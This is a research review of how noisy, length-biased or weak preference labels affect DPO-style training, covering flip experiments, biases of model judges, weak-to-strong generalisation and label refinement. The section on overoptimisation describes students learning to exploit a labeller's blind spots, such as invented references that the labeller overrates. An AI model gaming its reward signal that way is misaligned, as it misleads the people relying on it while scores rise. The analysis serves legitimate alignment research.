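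The results for larger students are less encouraging. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and scores a response by the student's average log-probability per token. They tested the student on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. The starting model scored 17.1%. SimPO raised this to 32.1% with unaltered labels but only to 25.1% with 20% of the labels flipped. Three more runs on unaltered labels averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.4, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

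GAPO, the same paper's method, gives less weight to pairs whose margin would shrink most under a small change to the student's parameters. Its score fell from 35.7% to 27.8% when labels were flipped. That was still higher than SimPO's score, but GAPO lost slightly more points than SimPO, which means much of its advantage existed before any labels were flipped.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) provides a check on the SimPO result. Its SimPO students, also based on Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 26.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with 10% of labels flipped and 24.5% with 20% flipped. Compared with the 32.1% that Cho, Kim and Kim report for unaltered labels, the score fell about 6 points as flips rose from 0 to 10%, and less than 2 points as they rose from 10% to 20%. Gao and colleagues' curve has the opposite pattern. But the 32.1% baseline comes from a different study, so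 the total loss is more trustworthy than its split between the two steps.

To put these results on one scale, the table below gives the share of the improvement from unaltered labels that remained after the flips. Improvement means the rise above the starting model's score, or above 50% where the opponent was the starting model. The table also includes a Pythia-2.8B student that Cho, Kim and Kim trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and scored by held-out preference accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The first two rows show the theoretical quantities from the previous section.

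| | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lead left, $1-2\eta$* | *80%* | *60%* | *40%* | *20%* |
| *Equivalent share of correct pairs, $(1-2\eta)^2$* | *64%* | *36%* | *16%* | *4%* |
| PaLM 2-XS, plans | 100% | 95% | 90% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first dataset | – | 86% | – | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second dataset | – | 66% | – | 27% |
| Second small model, first dataset | – | 72% | – | 32% |
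| Second small model, second dataset | – | 64% | – | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, held-out accuracy | 92% | 97% | 64% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B with SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 61% | 49–53% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B with SimPO, Arena-Hard | 88% | 73% | – | – |

Most students kept at least a fraction $1-2\eta$ of their improvement, so $1-2\eta$ is a reasonable pessimistic guess for the fraction kept. The AlpacaEval 2 results for Mistral-7B are the main exception.

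### When most labels are reversed

At flip rates above 50%, most labels favour the worse response. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 base model to imitate 40,000 good answers, then ran DPO on 40,000 preference pairs with the winner and loser swapped in every pair. Before DPO, the model scored 39.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DPO on the original labels raised the score to 45.1%, while DPO on the swapped labels reduced it to zero. With swapped labels, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, also fell to zero, from only 1.7% before DPO.

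Reversing every label preserves all of the information in the labels, although Saeidi and colleagues call this condition 100% noise. Training on the reversed labels teaches the student to prefer worse responses as consistently as training on the original labels taught it to prefer better ones.

Training on the original labels added 6 points on GSM8K, while training on the reversed labels removed 39. This is probably partly because DPO's loss only compares two responses. The student can widen the margin between them by making the good response extremely unlikely, and the loss does not control what it writes instead. The paper's own method, which also trains the student to imitate a trusted answer to each prompt, kept acceptable scores even when every pair was reversed.

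Few labellers are wrong on most pairs overall, but some are wrong on most pairs of a particular type, as Prometheus-7B-v2.0 was on RewardBench's misleading chat pairs. More data from such a labeller would make the student worse on that type of pair.

### How well the theory predicts the curves

In theory, $n$ labels with a flip rate of $\eta$ carry about as much information as $(1-2\eta)^2 n$ correct ones. Predicting a win rate from this also requires knowing how much the student's win rate would fall if it had fewer correct pairs. The first flips should have little effect on a student that has more pairs than it needs, but a noticeable effect on one that is still improving with every extra pair.

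Gao and colleagues' curve fits the case of plentiful data. Four pairs for each of about 93,000 summarisation prompts would give up to 370,000 pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, these are worth about 60,000 correct pairs, which is still plenty. Going from 30% to 40% cuts that number by three quarters, and going from 40% to 45% cuts it by three quarters again. This matches the measured curve, which falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. It also explains why training still helped at 45%, where the labels were still worth about 3,700 correct pairs.

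By the formula, 40,000 pairs with 25% of labels flipped are worth 10,000 correct pairs. Saeidi and colleagues did not try that flip rate, but their results provide an indirect test. They ran DPO on 10,000 and on 40,000 correct pairs, in both cases after imitation training on 40,000 good answers. The smaller set worked just as well. Both students scored 6.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and the student with fewer pairs did slightly better on GSM8K (46.8% against 45.1%) and Arena-Hard (7.8% against 5.3%). If lost information were the only harm, flipping a quarter of the 40,000 labels should have barely affected the student's scores.

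SimPO students, by contrast, seem to be short of data. When Cho, Kim and Kim trained some of them on random subsets of the unaltered data, held-out preference accuracy rose from 61.0% with 30% of the pairs to 66.5% with 50% and 72.4% with 70%, so extra pairs were still helping a great deal. Flipping 20% of the labels is equivalent to keeping 36% of the pairs, so a student this short of data should lose much of its improvement, as the Mistral-7B students did. The comparison is imperfect because using a smaller dataset also reduces the number of training steps, while flipping labels does not.

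A win rate also may not show that the score gaps a DPO student learns have shrunk. The study of PaLM 2-XS also reported the average probability that the judge gave to the student's plan, which reflects the strength of each preference. By that measure, the student kept 84% of its improvement with 30% of labels flipped, compared with 90% by win rate.

### Why no safe threshold appears

The only real threshold for random flips is 50%, though some individual curves seem to show a lower one, below which errors do no harm. The Pythia-2.8B student's accuracy was 63.3% with no added flips and 62.9% with 20%, then dropped to 58.5% with 30%. But accuracy was lower with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that chance moved these figures by about a point. The ten-seed averages on Anthropic's dialogues show a small but real loss by 20% and no such drop between 20% and 30%.

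Curves also start from different places. In Gao and colleagues' experiments and in the PaLM 2-XS one, the labels were perfectly accurate before any flips, because the labeller was also the judge. Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, by contrast, already contain errors. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% at random, the share of wrong labels becomes

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 35\%$$

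A point marked "20%" on a curve that counts only the added flips would sit near 35% on Gao and colleagues' curve, close to where their curve starts to steepen. For the same reason, a developer who has 25% of labels wrong would overestimate the loss in benefit by reading it at "25%" on the added-flips curve.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the pairs were made. In the planning data, one plan always came from a person and the other from PaLM 2-L, so the two differed in consistent ways. After DPO on unaltered labels, the student's implied reward was higher for the preferred plan in 94% of new pairs of this kind. A student can learn such an easy contrast from few labels, even if many of them are wrong. Gao and colleagues' pairs came from a single model and had no such consistent difference.

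The way researchers choose the final model can make the measured benefit of training fall more slowly as labels get worse. For PaLM 2-XS, they evaluated the last four saved versions of each student with the same judge and kept the best. This is a form of early stopping guided by accurate labels, and it may have removed some of the damage that flipped labels do late in training. A developer with only noisy labels cannot select versions this way.

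The measured harm from label errors can depend on the benchmark. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B models trained with SimPO lost about half of their improvement on AlpacaEval 2 but only about a quarter on Arena-Hard.

It is harder to say whether larger students are more sensitive to label errors. The 7-billion-parameter students did comparatively badly. These include the Mistral-7B students and the Llama-2-7B summariser that Liang and colleagues trained, which lost 6.6 points of win rate after one pass through data with 20% added flips. But these experiments also differed from the others in their data and benchmarks, and the Mistral-7B students were trained with a different loss. Isolating the effect of size would require training students of several sizes from one model family on the same flipped pairs.

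## Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a pattern

Two labellers with the same accuracy can train a student to behave differently. Random errors mostly cancel out, but errors that recur with some feature of the responses, such as their length, train the student to produce that feature. Model judges make many errors of this kind, and most of the flipping experiments described so far did not include them. Whether patterned errors do more harm than random ones at equal accuracy depends on which feature the labeller favours and how heavily the student is optimised.

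### Two labellers that are both right 80% of the time

Suppose everyone agrees on which response in each pair is better, and the worse response is longer in 40% of pairs. A random labeller gets 20% of pairs wrong, whatever their lengths. A length-biased labeller is always right when the better response is longer, but wrong half the time when it is shorter. Half of 40% is 20%, so both labellers are 80% accurate.

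Now imagine a student that scores responses on quality and length alone. It gives $a$ points for being the better response and $b$ points for being the longer one. Training fits the score gap to the log-odds of the labels, so

$$a+b=\ln\frac{1-\eta_{\text{long}}}{\eta_{\text{long}}},\qquad a-b=\ln\frac{1-\eta_{\text{short}}}{\eta_{\text{short}}}$$

where $\eta_{\text{long}}$ is the flip rate on pairs whose better response is longer, and $\eta_{\text{short}}$ is the flip rate on pairs whose better response is shorter.

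For the random labeller, both error rates are 0.2, which gives $a=1.39$ and $b=0$, so the student ignores length. For the length-biased labeller, $\eta_{\text{short}}=0.5$, so $a=b$ and the student weighs length as much as quality. It therefore has no preference between a good short answer and a poor long one, and more data will not change that. In a pool of nine such pairs, the probability that most labels are correct is 98% for the random labeller and 50% for the length-biased one. With nine thousand pairs, the probability for the length-biased labeller would still be about 50%.

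The weight given to length depends on how often length and quality conflict in the data. Each labeller below is 80% accurate overall and makes mistakes only when the worse response is longer.

| Worse response is longer in | Accuracy on those pairs | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 0% | Length decides |
| 25% | 20% | Length outweighs quality |
| 40% | 50% | Length and quality count equally |
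| 60% | 67% | Quality outweighs length |

In the top row the labeller simply picks the longer response every time.

The length-biased labeller correctly labels every pair whose better response is longer, while random flips weaken the preference for quality everywhere. A student trained on the biased labels may do well if it can write answers that are both long and good, but the bias does harm when the extra length is padding.

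Even a slight bias matters if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a change in human raters' state that raises the chance of preferring one response from 50% to 53%. This adds 0.12 to the gap between the two responses' fitted scores. If the reference model wrote both responses equally often, a DPO student with $\beta=0.1$ would write the favoured one 3.3 times as often as the other.

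Random errors average out at scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The theory predicts that, with noise, the trend needs more comparisons to appear.

### The biases of model judges

Many judges favour long responses, but so do people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. When judging overall quality, the two groups chose the longer response about equally often if the lengths were similar, but the judges did so 9 percentage points more often if one response was at least twice as long as the other.

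Longer responses usually contain more information, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Since even the direction of the bias varies between judges, a developer has to measure it for the particular judge being used.

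Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose, four of the five judges favoured markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Position bias has nearly vanished in some tests and persists in others. Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 on pairs of identical responses. Mikhailov and colleagues found almost none in their strongest judges, but Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response in both orders on 46% of comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgments when the order changed, on 46% of pairs in one long-form dataset and 56% in another. Position bias is easy to make harmless in training, because shuffling the order turns it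 into random error. It becomes a patterned error if, say, the larger model's response always comes first.

Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the average gap slightly, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The study compared models only with each other because the physicians' review was unfinished.

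Combining several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. When one of the five best judges in PRIMEAPE was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time. In 8.9% of cases, all five agreed on a verdict that the annotator had rejected, and their majority vote did no better than the best single judge. Some of these apparent errors may be the annotator's, because only one person labelled each pair before a review.

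### When the flips depend on length

Cho, Kim and Kim tested patterned errors by repeating their Pythia-2.8B experiment with labels flipped according to response length, so that the altered labels favoured shorter responses. The table gives held-out preference accuracy under random and length-based flips for DPO, their own method GAPO, and Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

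| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

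When 20% of labels were flipped, DPO lost almost none of its lead over guessing if the flips were random, but two thirds of it if they depended on length. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain, since DPO did worse with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%. But length-dependent flips did more damage than random ones for every method at every flip rate.

On length-dependent flips, Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above, and its accuracy fell below chance. This is probably because Dr.DPO tries to protect against wrong labels by giving less weight to pairs that contradict what the student has learned. Once the student has learned that shorter is better, those are often the correctly labelled pairs. GAPO did better than Dr.DPO, but at a 40% flip rate it was no better than plain DPO.

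### An image labeller with 80% accuracy

The closest comparison between a real labeller's errors and random flips comes from image generation. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, with a version of DPO for images. They took 5,000 human-labelled image pairs, kept the labels on a quarter, and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, label the rest. Qwen agreed with people on just over 80% of held-out pairs.

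Qwen's mistakes followed a pattern. When Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen tended to favour the image that kept to the requested content and artistic style, but it often failed to associate terms such as "8k" with realistic texture. People favoured images that looked photographic, even when the prompt had asked for a painting or the image left something out. Pham and colleagues give examples of this pattern but don't count how often it occurred. In some of the disagreements, Qwen also seems to have followed the prompt more faithfully than people did.

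DeDPO, their correction, uses the human-labelled pairs to estimate what Qwen's mistakes do to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\text{average loss on all pairs, with Qwen's labels}}_{\text{plentiful but biased}}+\underbrace{\text{average of (loss with human label}-\text{loss with Qwen's label)}}_{\text{human-labelled pairs only}}$$

The training target is 1 if the student should prefer a given image and 0 if it should not. If Qwen wrongly gives 0 on four similar pairs and a person has labelled one of them, the correction raises the target on that pair to 4 and leaves the other three at 0. The average is then 1, the correct value. This is a form of prediction-powered correction, and it works on average whatever pattern the errors follow, provided the human-labelled pairs are a random sample.

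The table shows PickScore results on two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. PickScore is the output of a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

| Labels and method | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
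| 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

DeDPO roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. For plain DPO, adding Qwen's labels lowered the score in one case and raised it in the other three. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts and chose SDXL trained with DeDPO over SDXL trained on all the human labels by about 57% to 30%. However, Gemini may have some of the same preferences as Qwen.

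Adding more synthetic labels did not make their errors average out. With the human labels fixed at about 1,200, plain DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.71 with roughly 4,000 Qwen-labelled pairs, 21.82 with 9,000 and 21.69 with 99,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The larger sets may also have contained poorer pairs, so label bias is not the only possible cause.

One result weakens the explanation for DeDPO's gains. Labels from CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people's only about half the time. Yet on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's and above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Labels no better than guesses should not add anything, so part of the gain must have another source. On SDXL, DeDPO scored 22.57 with CLIP's labels, the same as with human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

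Pham and colleagues also replaced Qwen's labels with true labels, of which 20% were flipped at random. Plain DPO then scored 21.49, lower than the 21.71 it reached with Qwen's patterned errors. This is the opposite of the result with length-dependent flips in the Pythia experiment. Random flips reverse obvious choices as well as close ones, while Qwen probably erred mostly on close ones. PickScore may also reward the faithfulness to the prompt that guided Qwen's choices, whereas the length-dependent flips trained the model toward a preference that conflicted with the test labels.

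Three existing methods for noisy labels did better than plain DPO on randomly flipped labels (scoring 21.51 to 21.66) but worse on Qwen's labels (21.52 to 21.64). DeDPO did best in both conditions.

### How harder training exploits a labeller's blind spots

Patterned errors also contribute to overoptimisation, because training pushes the student towards responses that the labeller overrates. Such responses may be rare at first, so a labeller can seem accurate and still be dangerous to train against.

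Suppose 89% of the reference model's answers are ordinary and worth 0 points, 10% are good and worth 1 point, and 1% contain invented references and are worth −1. The labeller scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the answers with invented references 2 points. As before, the ideal student reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the labeller's score. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization toward the labeller's scores.

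| Training | Answers with invented references | Labeller's average score | True average score | Label accuracy on the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 90% |
| $\beta=1$ | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 | 74% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 43% |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 | 3% |

The last column counts only pairs whose answers differ in true quality. Gentle training helps because the share of good answers grows faster than the share of bad ones. With stronger training, the labeller's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The labeller has not changed, but the student now mostly writes the kind of answer the labeller misjudges. An accuracy figure measured on the reference model's answers would not show this.

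Purely random errors leave less to exploit because they don't make any kind of answer look better on average. A reward model fitted to a small number of noisy labels will still overrate some answers by chance. Adding more pairs reduces that problem, but it doesn't reduce a judge's preference for markdown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes the same danger for judges that serve as reward models, where the student may learn to exploit their biases instead of writing better responses.

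### Why the type of noise seemed not to matter

Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise made little difference, but they drew each error independently of style. In the worked example's terms, $\eta_{\text{long}}$ and $\eta_{\text{short}}$ were about equal and $b$ was close to zero under all three of their noise types. They didn't test a labeller like the length-biased one, so their finding doesn't contradict the length-dependent results.

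Experiments with simulated robots provide a partial test of errors that follow a feature. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped 10% to 40% of the labels on pairs of movements, either uniformly or according to features such as the force applied at the joints. They then trained with RIME, a method that filters out labels likely to be wrong. In some settings RIME did much worse with feature-dependent errors than with uniform ones, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. But for a walking robot, RIME did better when the errors depended on joint force than when they were uniform, so a pattern can also make mistakes easier to detect.

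Some systematic errors barely affect the labels. For example, a rater who is consistently too generous can still put two responses in the right order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded ratings. Their accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without noise, 80.4% with 25% random noise, and between 80.8% and 84.6% with a systematic shift in the ratings.

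## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

A student trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms that model, because the labels bring out abilities the student already has. But the weaker model's mistakes follow a pattern, since they come from what it fails to understand, and a student that trains on them for long enough learns the pattern. In experiments on everyday dialogue, students trained on weak labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. On maths and coding problems, DPO on weak comparisons gave little or no improvement over imitation training alone.

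### Weak-to-strong generalization

If AI systems come to produce work that people cannot check, human labels will be the weak ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by having small models supervise large ones:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
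3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling for the student.

They then measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. A student that copied the weak model exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

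The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The stronger models outperformed the weaker models that labelled their training data in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions |
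| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest labellers, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Preference labels for ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the responses first |

The confidence loss, which lets the student keep a confident prediction when a label contradicts it, made the largest difference. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the classification tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried several such modifications on open models and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this loss.

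A student can outperform its labeller when their knowledge differs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that improves from 60% to 75% accuracy by learning from a labeller with 70% accuracy.

### Why reward modelling did worse

Preference labels are the case that matters most for alignment, and they gave the weakest results. Burns and colleagues did not determine the cause, though their experiments suggest partial explanations.

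Students fell short partly because they learned the labeller's mistakes. When the labeller was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning to predict the weak model's errors rather than memorising individual labels, since it had not seen any example twice. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would recover none of the performance gap. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires true labels, raised the recovery by only about 5 percentage points, so learning the labeller's mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

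The student may also have lacked an existing sense of what makes a response good. Burns and colleagues tested this by first training the student to predict the text of all the prompts and responses, good and bad, without showing it any preferences. This raised the recovery by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with ideal early stopping, it raised recovery to 30–40%, similar to the other tasks. But some of those responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned more from them than general familiarity with the material.

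Errors in the test labels might also explain the low recovery, because the "true" labels were human preferences. Random errors cannot explain it, because they leave PGR unchanged. If a fraction $\eta$ of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $\eta + (1-2\eta)a$. The added $\eta$ cancels in each difference in the PGR formula, and the factor $1-2\eta$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. Systematic errors could lower PGR, because the ceiling model learns the human labellers' quirks directly and scores higher on the test for reproducing them, while the student is exposed only to what the weak model has learned of them. A student could therefore recover little of the measured gap and still judge quality well.

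Tao and Li make a related objection, that accuracy on noisy preference labels is a questionable measure of alignment. They instead measured the quality of the text that the student models wrote, and reached a much more favourable conclusion.

### A tiny labeller that matched crowd workers

Tao and Li's small labeller, OPT-125M, agreed with the hidden human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs it labelled, but student models trained on its labels did as well as or slightly better than those trained on human labels for the same pairs. OPT-1.3B started with an average gold reward of 2.2 before fine-tuning and reached 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral-7B reached 7.90 with weak labels and 7.19 with human labels.

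The evidence that weak labels match human labels is stronger than the evidence that they outperform them. Over five random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger students also scored higher with weak labels, but GPT-4 rated weak-label and human-label students about equally in all five pairings it judged, on 100 prompts each.

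The main reason for the close result is that the human labels were a low bar. On the 39.4% of pairs where the small model and the human labeller disagreed, the gold reward model sided with the small model 44.3% of the time. By the gold model's standard, the human labels were therefore more accurate by only

$$0.394 \times (0.557 - 0.443) \approx 4.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 60.6% agreement rate makes the labeller look far worse than it was. The small model had learned from many people's choices, which averaged out some individual mistakes, while each human label was one crowd worker's opinion.

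Tao and Li tested how the disagreements affected training by separating them from the rest. They also flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random to create a second set with the same agreement rate. All rows below are for OPT-1.3B.

| Training pairs | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| Weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Weak labels, agreements only | 100% | 4.78 |
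| Weak labels, disagreements only | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| The randomly flipped pairs only | 0% | 1.53 |

Random flips harmed the student much more than the weak model's disagreements with people did. Training only on randomly flipped pairs left the student worse than it had been before fine-tuning, while training only on the weak model's disagreements improved it a good deal. When the weak model disagreed with people, the response it chose had a gold reward only 0.36 lower on average than the one it rejected, so the two responses were mostly close in quality. When it agreed with them, its choice averaged 2.27 higher.

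However, these rows do not compare random and patterned errors at equal accuracy. If the gold model agreed with 70% of the human labels, for example, about 65.5% of the weak labels would match the gold model's, but only 54% of the randomly flipped labels would.

Some of the improvement in every row came from imitation. Before DPO, each student learned to reproduce the responses its labeller had chosen, most of which were far better than those of an untuned OPT-1.3B. Without this stage, DPO reached 3.83 with weak labels and 3.77 with human labels, so imitation added about a point in both cases.

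The gold reward model may also favour the same kinds of replies as the weak labeller. In one example, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human labeller preferred a reply that asked what the user meant, while the weak model preferred one that named kale and broccoli. The gold model scored the clarifying question at 3.25 and the list at 6.82. Many users would also prefer the list, but if the gold model systematically underrated clarifying questions, the weak labels would look better than they are.

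Two larger labellers, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, were trained in the same way as OPT-125M and produced students of nearly the same quality. Even when the labeller was trained on a sixteenth of the human-labelled data, or about 6,000 pairs, its students came close to those trained on human labels.

### Where DPO on weak comparisons failed

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested weak labels on tasks where a response can be plainly wrong: school maths problems from GSM8K, database queries in SQL, and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions. The student's initial training data was also unreliable. A small model learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, then wrote demonstration answers to the other half for the larger student to imitate. A second small model labelled the preferences.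 It had learned to tell correct answers from the cruder ones that the first small model wrote partway through its own training.

The student that imitated the weak demonstrations outperformed the small model in all four pairings of models and tasks, but stayed well below a student that had imitated correct answers. DPO was meant to close some of this gap. In each round, the student wrote several responses to every question, the weak labeller compared them, and DPO trained the student on those comparisons. Performance either barely rose or got worse in all four pairings. On maths, with a 2-billion-parameter labeller and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round to 34.1% after four.

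The labels were at least part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced the weak labeller with one that checked answers against the truth, DPO did improve the same student, even though the student had started from flawed demonstrations.

Their explanation is that weak comparisons require a strong KL penalty, which prevents the student from changing enough to get rid of mistakes it learned from bad demonstrations. When the comparisons were perfect, a weaker penalty always gave better results. With weak comparisons, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement.

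A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the student makes a certain mistake nine times as often as it gets the step right, and the weak labeller prefers the right version 60% of the time. DPO then learns a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ and multiplies the odds of the right version by $e^{0.41/\beta}$:

- With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 1.5, and the mistake is still six times as common as the right step.
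- With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 57, and the right step becomes about six times as common as the mistake.

The smaller $\beta$ fixes this mistake. But if the labeller also prefers an invalid shortcut 60% of the time, the smaller $\beta$ multiplies the odds of that shortcut by 57 as well.

### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues propose using the same weak comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. One round of iterative label refinement works as follows:

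1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a fresh model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it did not train on. A model tested on its own training questions would tend to repeat the mistakes it had copied.
3. Ask the weak labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset. If more than 15% lost, replace those on which the labeller was most confident.
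5. Train a new student from the original base model on the updated demonstrations.

On the maths task, half of GSM8K's training set is about 4,250 questions, so each round could replace roughly 640 demonstrations. The student starts again from the base model, so it can end up far from the previous student without any KL penalty, and it does not inherit mistakes since removed from the data.

The replacements help if they fix more answers than they break. Take 100 questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right, and suppose the new answer is right on 55 of them. A labeller that is right 70% of the time accepts about 38 correct replacements and 14 wrong ones, a net gain of about 25 correct answers. If the new answer is right on only 40 of the questions, the net gain shrinks to 10, and with a labeller that is right 60% of the time there is no gain. The labeller is essential in practice,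 since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without any comparisons.

The table shows the student's accuracy on the maths task.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, new responses against demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

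The middle row is the most informative because it tests DPO with the same kind of comparison that refinement uses. Accuracy still fell, so refinement's advantage seems to come from rewriting the data and retraining. Refinement also beat DPO in the other three pairings of models and tasks. The gains are modest, though, and each round requires training two models on half of the data and a third on all of it.

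DPO did better in a study with human workers. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and other workers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. Llama 3 70B learned from both. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO also improved it, slowly with a strong KL penalty and quickly but only briefly with a weak one. Ye and colleagues note that these results resembled their simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, probably because comparing two such answers is easy even in a hurry.

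All of these experiments used DPO. A pipeline with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning might handle weak comparisons differently.

### Weighting labels by the labeller's confidence

Ye and colleagues used only the 15% of comparisons about which the weak labeller was most confident for DPO training. Accuracy on the maths task after one round was 36%, compared with 32% when they used all the comparisons. A weak labeller's confidence is therefore useful even when its labels are poor overall.

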